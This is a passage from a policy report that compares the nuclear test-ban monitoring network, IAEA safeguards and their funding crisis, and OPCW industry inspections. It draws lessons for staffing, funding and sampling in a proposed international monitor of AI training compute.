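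A compute monitor could share its findings in the same way, but it would have more trouble collecting them. The shock from an explosion crosses borders, so a sensor in Finland can detect a test in Asia. A training run produces no such signal, so the monitor would need instruments or staff inside the data centre.

### Running a network without a treaty in force

The treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, all of which took part in the last stage of the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. Nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel signed but never ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026,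 but the treaty still cannot take effect without those nine.

The CTBTO therefore doesn't legally exist yet. A Preparatory Commission of all the signatories does its work, with a staff known as the Provisional Technical Secretariat. The treaty requires the monitoring to be ready on the day the treaty takes effect. Nobody could know in 1996 when that would be, so the signatories started building straight away. They have run each station since its completion under what they call provisional operation, collecting and sharing real data even though the treaty is not yet in force.

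States that refuse to be bound by the test ban have been willing to host and pay for the instruments that would enforce it. Russia hosts 32 of the network's facilities, and the last of them went into service in December 2023, shortly after Russia revoked its ratification. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that Russia still runs its stations and sends the data to Vienna. Russia also told other governments in 2024 that it continued to take full part in the treaty's work, according to JIIA's *Preserving the Nuclear Test Moratorium at the NPT Review Conference* (2026). In 2025 the CTBTO certified a new infrasound station in China. The United States has never ratified the treaty but has long been the largest contributor. *The CTBT is in danger* (2019) put its share at 22.47% of the budget. This record is encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor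 AI compute before the United States and China agree on a treaty.

In August 2019 an explosion at a missile test site on Russia's White Sea coast killed at least five people and released radiation. Two days later the radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data, and two more Russian stations, at Bilibino and Zalesovo, soon did the same. The operators reported communication problems. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, pointed out that sending the data was voluntary. Bilibino and Zalesovo started transmitting again later that month. The accident wasn't a nuclear test, but it exposed a weakness of operating the network provisionally. A data centre owner who had agreed to a power meter on the same voluntary terms could switch it off just when its readings were most needed.

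The other weakness is that no state can request an inspection until the treaty is in force, because the executive council that would approve it doesn't exist yet. Under the treaty, a state with suspicions could first ask the suspected country to explain. If the answer didn't satisfy it, it could request an on-site inspection, which 30 of the council's 51 members would have to approve. (In MIRI's draft AI treaty, by contrast, either the United States or China could block a challenge inspection.) A team would then search up to 1,000 square kilometres for evidence such as radioactive gas and aftershocks. For now, the CTBTO can only run practice inspections.

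The CTBTO practises inspections with a roster of about 240 stand-in inspectors. In November 2026, around 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an entire inspection in Namibia, where the organisers had planted fake evidence. It was the first full exercise since 2014. The organisation had planned to hold it in Sri Lanka in 2025, but Sri Lanka pulled out that February.

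Inspections matter most for small explosions. According to *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* (Floyd, 2026), the sensors can reliably detect an explosion equal to 500 tons of TNT, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, anywhere in the world. That is better than the 1,000 tons the designers had aimed for. But the treaty also bans explosions below 500 tons, and Floyd told Kommersant that the sensors will never detect those close to zero. President Trump has accused Russia and China of secret testing, which both deny. If the alleged tests were small enough, the network couldn't settle the matter. Inspections might, but they are unavailable.

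While operating provisionally, the CTBTO has succeeded with sensors that never have to enter a suspected test site, but it has never carried out a real inspection. This is the most discouraging part of its record for AI compute, because a compute monitor would most need access to the inside of buildings.

### Thirty years of building

At the end of 2025, the CTBTO had certified 293 of the 321 stations as meeting all its technical requirements. Another 8 were complete but uncertified, and 2 were under construction. The CTBTO was negotiating contracts for 5 more and had not started on the remaining 13.

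The network had 180 of its 337 facilities, counting laboratories, in place by October 2006 and 304 by September 2017. Progress since then has been very slow. The CTBTO certified only two more stations between mid-2023 and the end of 2025, and at that rate the remaining 28 would take about 35 years.

The main obstacle to completing the network is probably political rather than financial. The CTBTO credits political agreements and diplomacy for recent progress in places where little had happened before, and no amount of money can put a station in a country whose government doesn't want one. A body monitoring AI compute could face the same difficulty with the last few data centres on its list.

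The test ban effort cost about $3.15 billion from 1997 to 2025. Around 80% of that went to verification, including $558 million for a Capital Investment Fund that pays to install and upgrade stations. The 2025 budget was $139.31 million.

The CTBTO had 325 staff on fixed-term contracts at the end of 2025, 13 more than a year earlier, and fewer than 5% of its posts were vacant. About two-thirds of the staff work on verification: 103 at the data centre, 78 on the stations, 33 on inspections and 4 on quality control. The data centre therefore has roughly one employee for every three stations. The hypothetical compute monitor described earlier has one analyst for every five sites, which may well be too few. The two jobs are different, and many of the CTBTO's data centre staff write software or maintain systems, but a compute monitor would need people to do that work too.

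### How much of the network works on a given day

A certified station can still break down, lose power or lose its connection. The CTBTO measures this with data availability, the share of the expected data that a station delivers. Multiplying availability by the share of planned stations that have been certified gives a simple estimate of functioning capacity:

functioning capacity = (certified stations ÷ planned stations) × data availability

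The table uses station counts from the end of 2025 and availability figures for 2024.

| Network | Planned | Certified | Data availability | Functioning capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 87.82% | 79% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84.14% | 77% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 84.52% | 85% |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 97.54% | 88% |
| Radionuclide (particles) | 80 | 73 | 95.53% | 87% |
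| Noble gas detectors | 40 | 26 | 87.32% | 57% |

Excluding the noble gas detectors, the 321-station network provides the equivalent of about 264 stations running all the time, or 82% of the total. The CTBTO could also truthfully describe the network as 94% installed or 91% certified. An 82% result is good for equipment in Antarctica, on remote islands and at the bottom of the sea, but it leaves a capacity gap of 18%, about twice the 9% of stations that are not certified.

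The noble gas detectors are by far the weakest part, at 57%, yet the xenon they detect may be the only direct evidence that an underground explosion was nuclear. The CTBTO had installed 32 of the 40 planned detectors by the end of 2025 and certified 26. It is replacing some with more sensitive models, and installed five of those that year. Only five of its 16 laboratories were certified for noble gas work. Nuclear reactors and other sources also release xenon, creating a constantly changing background that makes a faint trace from a test harder to recognise.

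The CTBTO announced the completion of its hydroacoustic network in June 2017, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2018), and all 11 stations are certified. But in 2024 the network delivered less than 85% of its data. With so few stations, a long failure at one station has a large effect. At Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, part of a station needs a new section of undersea cable. The CTBTO spent 2025 ordering the cable and checking a ship, and scheduled the repair for 2026.

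This calculation treats all stations as equal, although losing one near a test site may matter far more than losing one in a crowded region, where it may make no difference. It also counts stations that are complete but uncertified as zero, even if they send useful data. And a yearly average hides short gaps. If four out of 80 radionuclide stations stopped sending data for ten days, as four Russian ones roughly did in 2019, average availability for the year would fall by about 0.14 percentage points, too little to notice in the annual figure.

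Some published figures also leave out failures. The communications network that links the stations to Vienna was available 96.6% of the time in 2025, against a target of 99.5%. The CTBTO also gives an adjusted figure of 99.6%, which excludes sites with long power cuts or maintenance work. The adjusted figure is a fair way to judge the contractor who runs the links, but the lower one is right for judging the monitoring, because analysts in Vienna get no data from a station without power, whoever is to blame.

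### What a half-built network could detect

North Korea carried out all six known nuclear tests since 1998, while the network was at different stages of construction. Pérez Campos (2025) compared the results in *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System*. The last column gives the area within which analysts were confident the explosion took place.

| Test | Seismic magnitude | Facilities installed | Stations that detected it | Likely area (km²) |
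| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2006 | 4.1 | 180 (53%) | 22 | 880 |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 252 (75%) | 61 | 265 |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 286 (85%) | 96 | 181 |
| January 2016 | 4.8 | 301 (89%) | 102 | 193 |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | 302 (90%) | 108 | 153 |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 304 (90%) | 134 | 109 |

(The CTBTO's background document gives 189 stations for the last test instead of 134.)

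The result in the first row is the most impressive, because the network had barely half its facilities in place when it detected a small explosion and located it to within 880 square kilometres. The treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, so inspectors would have known where to search, although no one was able to send them.

Much of the apparent improvement in locating later tests came from bigger bombs. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, and the 2017 test was about two steps above the one in 2006, so it shook the ground about a hundred times as strongly. The tests of February 2013 and January 2016 make a fairer comparison because they were almost the same size. The CTBTO added 15 facilities between those two tests, but the located area was slightly larger in 2016. For explosions like these, the last tenth of the network seems to add little.

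The missing stations still matter. North Korea announced its tests and used a single site that many governments were already watching. A small, secret test somewhere unexpected would be much harder to detect, and the missing stations and noble gas detectors could determine whether anyone found out. But the record is good evidence that a monitoring system can be useful before it is finished. A compute monitor that covered only the largest data centres in its first years could produce valuable findings too.

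By the end of 2025, 22 states also had agreements to use the stations' data for tsunami warnings, which gives coastal countries a reason to support the network even if they rarely think about nuclear testing.

### Stations that grow old together

The CTBTO built most of its stations within about fifteen years, so many of them are wearing out at around the same time. Grobbelaar (2025), who works on the network's upkeep, writes that a large share will soon have run continuously for more than 20 years.

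Perez Campos and Grobbelaar (2025), in *The development of a long term strategy for the sustainment*, told a conference in Vienna in September 2025 that 36% of the stations, roughly 100, were already due for new equipment. They warned that spare parts were running low, that stations of the same age could fail at the same time, and that delaying the work could send costs out of control. They argued against running equipment until it breaks, because a station can then go for a long time without sending any data.

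Until recently, it was sensible to put off replacing equipment. The CTBTO kept equipment that proved robust beyond its planned life and spent the money on parts that failed more often. Its annual report describes this as a success but adds that equipment can't run indefinitely past its useful life. Engineers call the resulting backlog technical debt. It doesn't appear in a budget, and for years it has little visible effect on the data.

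In 2025 the CTBTO finished 13 replacement projects and had 49 more under way. It also made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were close to failing. At 13 projects a year, it would need about eight years to deal with 100 stations, and others would come due for replacement in the meantime. With 49 projects already under way, the pace could pick up if funding continues.

The CTBTO presented detailed costings to its members in 2025 but did not include them in its public report. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar, giving their own views, mentioned a "critical funding gap" but gave no figure. The gap can be roughly estimated from the $558 million that has gone into the Capital Investment Fund since 1997. Spending that sum again over the next 20 years would take about $28 million a year, compared with the $23.5 million the CTBTO spent from the fund in 2025. The true gap could be larger,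 because most of the original money was spent at 2000s prices, or smaller, because the $558 million already includes some upgrades and new equipment at an existing site costs less than a whole station. The estimate still suggests that upkeep will cost about as much as construction did, which the founders of a monitoring body can easily overlook.

A compute monitor would face this problem sooner, because data centres install new chips every few years and its sensors would have to keep up. It might have to replace its first sensors before the network was complete.

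The auxiliary seismic stations have a further problem because the treaty makes each host country pay to run and maintain them, while the CTBTO's regular budget covers only authenticating the data and sending it to Vienna. Many hosts have little money for this, and the equipment is ageing in harsh conditions (Sundod, Pereira and colleagues, 2026). Stations in a well-run national or foreign network usually manage, but others depend on donors. In 2025, Italian and EU money got two Indonesian stations sending data again, according to the CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025).

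Auxiliary stations, which their host countries fund, delivered 84% of their data in 2024, and centrally funded primary stations delivered 88%. The gap is small, so the figures don't really support the idea that host funding makes stations fail. Host funding seems to work well enough in countries that can afford it and badly in those that can't, and the 84% average combines the two. A compute monitor that asked each state to pay for the instruments on its own soil would probably have the same trouble in poorer countries, though most of the world's AI chips are in rich countries and in China.

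Donors can rescue individual stations but give far too little to cover general upkeep. The EU, an especially loyal supporter, has given more than €36 million since 2006. That is about €1.8 million a year, or a little over 1% of the CTBTO's annual budget.

### A frozen budget and unpaid contributions

In late 2025, as replacement costs were growing, the members adopted a zero nominal growth budget for 2026 and 2027, which kept the 2026 budget at its 2025 level of $139.31 million. If prices rise by 3% a year, that sum will buy about 6% less in 2027 than it did in 2025, a loss of roughly $8 million.

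This was easier to bear because the CTBTO had $26.1 million left over from 2022 and 2023. Members let it keep $12.4 million, of which $9.9 million went to the upkeep of stations, but kept their claim to the other $13.7 million. Some members were well aware of the need. In May 2025, thirteen states, including France, Germany and Mexico, had submitted to a UN meeting a working paper whose title described sustaining the network as "a critical step" for the credibility of the test moratorium (*Sustaining the International Monitoring System of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban-Treaty Organization*, 2025).

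Members have also become slower to pay. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had collected 84.3% of the year's assessed contributions in dollars and 83.5% of those in euros, down from 95.4% and 93.4% a year earlier. Of 187 signatories, 104 had paid in full. If the assessments roughly matched the budget, about $22 million was unpaid, almost as much as the CTBTO spent from its Capital Investment Fund that year.

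The American share is around 22%, so a late payment by the United States alone could cause a gap of that size. In the 2000s, its arrears grew so large that it temporarily lost its vote in the Preparatory Commission. Losing a vote is a mild penalty in a body that tries to settle its budget by consensus, and the prospect of it did not stop the United States from running into arrears.

It's hard to tell how much damage the missing money has done so far. The CTBTO left $5.3 million of its General Fund budget unspent in 2025, which may mean that the late payments had not yet forced it to cancel much, or that managers were holding money back because of them.

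In May 2026 the EU (2026) noted that payments had improved slightly, but it was concerned about the frozen budget and the growing technical debt, and asked what the staff would do if contributions stayed unpaid. The members' working group on finance called for a revised 2027 budget, and in June the EU (2026) wanted to see more of the contingency plans. The staff presented the revised budget in July.

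In late August, the EU (2026) reported that data availability had remained high in the first half of the year. This shows that the stations were working, but it is little evidence that the budget is adequate, because equipment the CTBTO bought years ago can keep sending data long after the money to replace it has run short. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond* raised the question of how long governments would support an organisation whose treaty isn't in force. Governments have supported it for thirty years, but for most of that time they were paying for new stations, and they have yet to show that they will pay to replace old ones.

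## The International Atomic Energy Agency and the cost of late payment

In June 2026 the IAEA was about ten weeks away from running out of money. Unlike the CTBTO, which has never been able to send inspectors to a suspected test site, the IAEA has inspectors in nuclear plants all year round. It also has treaties in force, 182 member states and nearly seventy years of practice, which helps explain why Støre and so many researchers mention it when they propose a monitor for AI.

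### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the checks the IAEA uses to establish that a state isn't diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept these checks on all their nuclear material.

A state begins by declaring what material it has, where it is and how each plant is laid out. Operators then keep accounts, much as a bank does, and the state reports changes to Vienna. At regular intervals the operator takes stock, and inspectors check the result with a simple sum:

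material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 350 kg, it should have 450 kg left. If inspectors find 447 kg, either 3 kg is missing or the measurements are slightly off. The IAEA's threshold is 8 kg, roughly the amount a state would need for a first bomb, so a 3 kg discrepancy wouldn't cause much alarm. The method works less well at the biggest plants. At a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% measurement error comes to 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, even if nobody has taken anything.

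Seals and cameras help compensate for that uncertainty. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors know that nobody has opened the container since their last visit, so they don't have to measure the contents again. Cameras record anything that moves through a storage hall. Inspectors call the result continuity of knowledge. If they lose it, they have to re-establish what is there.

During an inspection, staff compare the records with the material, count and weigh items, replace seals and take samples for the laboratory. How often they inspect depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. They need to check highly enriched uranium every month, but fresh fuel for an ordinary power station only once a year. Many states have also accepted an additional protocol, which lets inspectors visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material.

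Much of the IAEA's safeguards work happens at headquarters. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) divides safeguards into four processes: collecting and evaluating information, designing an approach for each state, carrying out the checks, and drawing conclusions. Of the €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, €68.6 million, or 40%, goes to the three divisions that run inspections. Another €25 million goes to instruments, €18 million to computer systems, €14 million to information analysis and €13 million to laboratories. A body monitoring AI compute that budgeted mainly for inspectors would probably have far too little for everything else.

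*Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*, a September 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times by John Tilemann and John Carlson, puts the number of inspectors at about 800 and says they carry out almost 3,000 verification activities in the field each year. Tilemann is a former chief of staff to two of the agency's heads, and Carlson is a fellow at the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. Their figure of 800 is hard to reconcile with the budget. If the three inspection divisions employed 800 inspectors, they would have less than €86,000 for each, including travel and support staff, and a professional post in Vienna costs well over that. At €150,000 per person, the same money would pay for about 460 staff of all kinds. The 800 are more likely the whole safeguards staff, including analysts, technicians and laboratory workers.

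The count of 3,000 activities is more plausible. Dividing the verification budget by that count gives a rough cost of €57,000 per activity, including all the work at headquarters. At that rate, the hypothetical compute inspectorate described earlier would spend around €114 million a year on its 2,000 visits.

### Dues and donations

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, of which members owe €439.0 million as assessed contributions. IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) divides the bill using the United Nations scale, adjusted for the difference in membership. The United States, the largest payer, has a base rate of 25%, compared with 22% at the UN. China's rate is roughly 19%, compared with about 20% at the UN. Some poorer members pay a reduced rate towards safeguards, and 32 members, most of them rich, make up the difference.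 Payment is due within 30 days of the bill or on 1 January, whichever is later.

The two largest payers therefore owe close to 45% of the total. A summary attached to the Korea Times article wrongly gives the agency's whole annual budget as $250 million. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, the version on the publisher's site, makes clear that this figure is the combined American and Chinese share. Even for that share it looks high, since 45% of €439 million is €198 million, or about $217 million at November's exchange rate. The whole regular budget is worth about $485 million.

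The IAEA also receives voluntary contributions. The Group of 77 (2026), the main alliance of developing countries at the UN, told the agency's budget committee in May that these made up 34.7% of the IAEA's €708.2 million revenue in 2025. They had fallen by 5.1% in a year, which accounts for most of the drop in total revenue from €724.1 million.

Some of this money goes to verification, which most people would regard as the agency's core work. For 2026 the IAEA lists €40.2 million of running costs for verification as unfunded, meaning that the work is planned but depends on finding a donor. It lists another €11.1 million for verification equipment and other investments, for which the regular budget provides only €1 million. About 23% of planned spending on verification therefore depends on donations. For nuclear security, which means protecting material from thieves and terrorists, the share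 is 85%.

The United States is also the largest voluntary donor. Reporting on an earlier cash shortage in 2023, NEI Magazine cited an estimate that American assessed and voluntary payments together came to $200 million a year. The American share of the regular budget, a quarter, is about $120 million, so perhaps $80 million of the total was voluntary. Tilemann and Carlson worry that voluntary funding gives donors too much influence over the agency's priorities. The Group of 77 has a similar concern, but also wants more of the budget to go to technical cooperation, such as cancer treatment and farming projects, and less to work that mainly interests rich countries. A compute monitor wouldn't have to divide its budget like this, but poorer members might have little reason to support it.

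Most of the agency's spending is hard to cut quickly. Salaries and benefits cost €324.1 million, or 74% of the operational budget, and shared building services cost €36.1 million. Everything else, including travel, equipment, contractors and training, comes to about €76 million. If the United States withheld its annual dues of about €110 million, the IAEA could cancel all of this other spending and still be unable to pay for both its staff and its building services in full.

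### More material, less purchasing power

The IAEA says it applies safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material and a record number of facilities, and expects both to grow quickly as countries build more reactors. Its membership grew by 20 in ten years, to 180 in mid-2025, but many new members have very little nuclear material, so membership is a weak measure of inspection work. New types of plant are a better measure. Finland and Sweden plan to bury spent fuel deep in rock, where inspectors will not be able to measure it again, so the checks have to be right before burial. Japan is building a large plant to make fuel containing plutonium.

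The budget hasn't kept up, which Tilemann and Carlson attribute to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of the main Western contributors formed in the 1960s to restrain spending by international organisations. In the 1980s the group began insisting on zero real growth, under which budgets rise only as fast as prices. This later became zero nominal growth, the cash freeze that the CTBTO's members have also adopted.

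The IAEA has moved between zero real growth, where the budget rises only with inflation, and no increase at all. In January 2023 it proposed a budget of €422.5 million for the year, including an extra 4.9% for inflation, and members approved a revised budget. *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* kept to zero real growth. For 2026 and 2027 the agency again proposed zero real growth, with a 3.8% increase each year for inflation, but members agreed to no increase.

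| Year | Regular budget | Regular budget in 2025 prices | Verification budget in 2025 prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | €442.1m | €442.1m | €171.4m |
| 2026 | €442.1m | €425.9m | €165.1m |
| 2027 | €442.1m | €410.3m | €159.1m |

The table is based on costs rising by 3.8% a year, as the agency expects. Over the two years, the freeze costs the agency €51 million compared with its original proposal. Consumer prices account for about two points of the 3.8%, and a correction factor in the agency's formula accounts for the other 1.8. A member that distrusted the formula could argue that the real cut is nearer 2% a year. Even at that rate, ten years of frozen budgets would reduce what the agency can buy by 18%, compared with 31% at 3.8%.

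The agency identified €4.4 million in savings over two years, and it has tried to send fewer people on trips and to make the trips shorter. By the end of 2023 it also owed about €409 million for the health insurance of retired staff, and it pays these costs as they come up instead of setting money aside. Most UN agencies have the same problem with health insurance. The IAEA therefore had little slack when its members began to pay late.

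### The cash crisis of 2025 and 2026

The IAEA had already faced this in 2023, when Grossi said it was weeks from running out of money (World Nuclear News, *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*). Members responded, and its finances were sound throughout 2024.

In November 2025 Grossi warned the board again, blaming late payment of dues. All EU members had paid for 2025 and earlier years, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025), so other members owed the missing money. AllMind AI's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, an automated summary of Grossi's speech, gives the overdue amount as roughly €135 million. The summary is a weak source, but the figure is consistent with later events.

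The accounts for 2025 showed €124.2 million outstanding, an increase that the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) called "unprecedented". The EU described the amount outstanding as nearly a third of the year's assessment, but it is 28% on the agency's own figures. One unpaid American bill would explain most of it. Tilemann and Carlson say that the United States and China had increasingly failed to pay on time, while Japan, South Korea and Australia paid promptly and in full.

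Calling the delays "bullying behaviour" may be too strong. The United States has paid many UN bodies late for decades, partly because its budget year starts in October. That habit explains an empty account in the summer much better than €124 million still unpaid at the end of December.

The same accounts show that the IAEA used 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025, slightly more than the year before, so late payment evidently hadn't forced it to cut much by then. The agency must have relied on cash it already held, and it probably entered 2026 with very little left, which the spending figure alone would not reveal.

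The situation was worse by June 2026. Grossi told the board that the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). More than half the members, including some of the largest contributors, hadn't paid for the year. Grossi said the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. Safeguards agreements bind the IAEA as well as the state, so it can't choose to stop applying safeguards in a country.

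The largest payers can create such a deadline on their own. The agency spends about €36.8 million a month. If the United States and China paid nothing and every other member paid in full on 1 January, it would have €241 million, enough to last until the middle of July. Actual payments differed from this example because many smaller members were also late and some members may have paid old debts.

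The savings the EU mentioned in June, including cuts to staff benefits, were the agency's response to its frozen budget and would not have brought in the missing dues. Tilemann and Carlson add that uncertainty forces the agency to reschedule or cancel planned activities, though they give no examples. Neither the EU nor the Group of 77 mentioned a cancelled inspection in its statements that spring. There is strong evidence of a serious threat to the agency's work, but little evidence that late payment had already reduced the number of inspections.

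The agency did not shut down in mid-August, and the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, opened in Vienna on 14 September as planned. Some members must have paid or the agency must have slowed its spending, quite possibly both. Tilemann and Carlson still described the crisis as ongoing that month. On 20 October, Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, wrote that the reported limits affected two leading nonproliferation agencies, even though the State Department had said that both directly advanced American security. The IAEA is very likely one of them, since there are so few such agencies. If so, part of the delay had become deliberate policy, which reminder letters won't change. The chemical weapons agency was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget in November, largely because of unpaid American dues, according to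 Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*.

The IAEA's only penalty for late payment is the loss of voting rights for members more than two years behind. A government that always pays a year late never loses its vote. Tilemann and Carlson think the rule has been enough to prevent long defaults, which seems right, but an agency that spends €36.8 million a month can run out of cash long before a debt is two years old.

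### A month's money in reserve

The agency guards against late payment with its Working Capital Fund, a reserve it can spend while it waits for dues and refill when they arrive. The fund has held about €15 million for many years, which is less than two weeks' spending.

Before the crisis began, members had asked for a plan to enlarge the reserve fund, and in July 2025 the staff were still preparing one. They circulated a paper with several options in early 2026, and the Group of 77's *G-77 and China statement during the Informal Meeting* (2026) shows that members were expecting informal talks about it that February. By May there was a specific proposal to raise the fund to one-twelfth of the regular budget. The European Union supported it in *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), but expected members to discuss the practical details in 2027. The agency therefore went through the summer of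 2026 with its old reserve.

| | Amount | Days of regular budget spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing fund | about €15m | 12 |
| Proposed fund | €36.8m | 30 |
| Dues unpaid at the end of 2025 | €124.2m | 103 |

The larger fund would have given the IAEA about 18 more days, moving the June deadline from mid-August to early September. This would help when a big payment arrives a few weeks late. It would do little about a debt of more than three months' spending, and nothing about money that never comes, because then nobody refills the fund.

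Members would have to fund a much larger reserve up front, and the countries that pay late would owe the largest shares of the increase. A reserve big enough to cover a missing American contribution might also make it easier for the United States to pay late, since the delay would cause no visible problems. That worry is reasonable, but it isn't a good argument against a one-month reserve, because the agency has come close to running out of cash in three of the past four years and that prospect hasn't made the largest members pay on time.

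### Iran and the limits of money

Inspections in Iran stopped while the IAEA was short of cash, leaving the agency unable to monitor the nuclear material it most wanted to check. The cash shortage had almost nothing to do with the halt in inspections.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. IAEA inspections were then suspended, and the agency described the suspension as inevitable and complete (IAEA, 2025). On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on how inspections would resume. According to a later IAEA statement (2025), by November inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged facilities but none of the attacked sites.

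After new attacks in late February 2026, the agency withdrew its inspectors from Iran. Its next inspection was in early June, at the Bushehr power station. In September Grossi told the General Conference that the June visit had been the only field verification in Iran for six months, according to Mehr News Agency's *70th regular session of IAEA GC kicks off in Vienna*. Tilemann and Carlson's statement that inspections continue at Bushehr makes access sound better than it was.

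| Date | The agency's money | Inspections in Iran |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | No warning yet | All stop after the attacks |
| November 2025 | Serious cash shortage | Resumed at almost all undamaged sites |
| February 2026 | Members due to discuss a larger reserve | All stop after new attacks |
| June 2026 | Enough until mid-August | One visit, to Bushehr |
| September 2026 | Crisis continues | None since the June visit |

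Inspections had partly recovered in November 2025, even though cash was already running short, and they stopped when the bombing started again. This suggests that lack of money was not the cause.

Iran's refusal is the other part of the explanation. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that the attacks had destroyed the legal, technical and operational basis for normal safeguards, and said that Iran had given access to all unaffected facilities, as quoted in AM 920 The Answer's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access*. The board rejected this and demanded access to the rest. Iran had a real point about safety, because nobody can run a routine inspection under bombardment. But safety is a much weaker reason for not sending the agency the report that the safeguards agreement requires on the damaged sites and the material in them.

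Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons. The IAEA counts 25 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, which is consistent with Grossi's estimate of up to ten bombs. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month. By September 2026 they had missed about fifteen checks in a row, and the agency had lost continuity of knowledge, so it could not say how much of the uranium was left or where it was.

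No contribution from any member could have made those fifteen checks possible. Another million euros would not have produced another inspection at the attacked sites in Iran, or in North Korea, which expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009. By contrast, if the IAEA had cancelled visits in Belgium or Brazil in September because it couldn't pay for the flights, a million euros would have restored them within weeks.

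The two problems are partly linked, though, because lost access can be expensive. The IAEA pays to keep people and equipment ready to return to North Korea, although it currently carries out no inspections there. In Iran, inspectors would have to find the material, measure it again and reconstruct what had happened to it, which is far more work than a monthly check of seals. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that everyone expected it to verify any agreement that ended the conflict, and Grossi said it was ready. By the agency's own forecast, an agreement reached at the end of that summer would have come just after its money ran out.

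## Chemical weapons inspections and the 2026 budget crisis

In late 2026, Syria's new government wanted inspectors to find and destroy the old regime's chemical weapons, but the agency that sends them had run short of money. The obstacle was different in Iran, where more money would not have gotten the nuclear agency any inspections at the attacked sites.

That agency is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its 193 member states are the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The last declared stockpile had been destroyed by 2023, and the agency has since turned to preventing new weapons, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. Much of that work takes place at ordinary chemical companies, which makes the OPCW a closer comparison for a compute monitor than the nuclear agency is. A chemical plant,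 like a data centre, usually belongs to a private company with trade secrets, and its owner could switch it from permitted to forbidden work with no change visible from outside.

### How the agency picks a factory

The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to the risk they pose and how much industry needs them. Companies that handle more than a set amount of these chemicals report to their own government, which sends a declaration to The Hague every year. A fourth group covers plants that make large quantities of ordinary organic chemicals, in most cases more than 200 tonnes a year. These plants don't handle any listed chemicals, but some have equipment that could.

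The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Type of plant | Example of what it handles | Inspections in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | Nerve agents such as VX, in tiny amounts for research or defence | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | 49 |
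| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas that now goes into plastics | 10 |
| Other organic chemical plants | Common solvents | 130 |

States have declared roughly 5,000 plants that inspectors may visit. About 4% get a visit in a year, but the rate varies a lot by type. Inspectors go to Schedule 1 and 2 sites fairly often, depending on the risk. For the other two groups, a computer draws plants at random, weighted by geography and by what the agency knows about each plant. The larger of these two groups has more than 4,000 plants, so at 130 visits a year the average plant waits over thirty years for a visit.

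The convention also caps these random visits at three plus 5% of a country's declared plants, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 plants can receive at most eight visits, and one with 1,000 can receive only 20. The same rule for data centres would give the lightest coverage to the United States and China.

Random sampling is cheap, but it works best against cheating that involves many sites over a long period. If a government needed ten plants for a weapons programme, and each had a 4% chance of a visit in a year, inspectors would have about a 34% chance (1 − 0.96^10) of reaching at least one of them that year. A forbidden training run might need only one data centre for 100 days. At the same annual rate, the chance of a visit during the run would be about 1%.

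Visiting 4% of the 500 data centres in the earlier staffing estimate each year would take two inspectors instead of 200. That is clearly too few for the biggest sites. A compute monitor would do better to copy the OPCW's tiers than its average inspection rate. If inspectors visited the 50 largest sites four times a year and a random tenth of the other 450 once, the 245 visits would take about 25 inspectors. Since a few very large sites hold most of the chips, this would probably reduce coverage only a little while needing far fewer inspectors than the original 200.

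### Keeping a company's secrets

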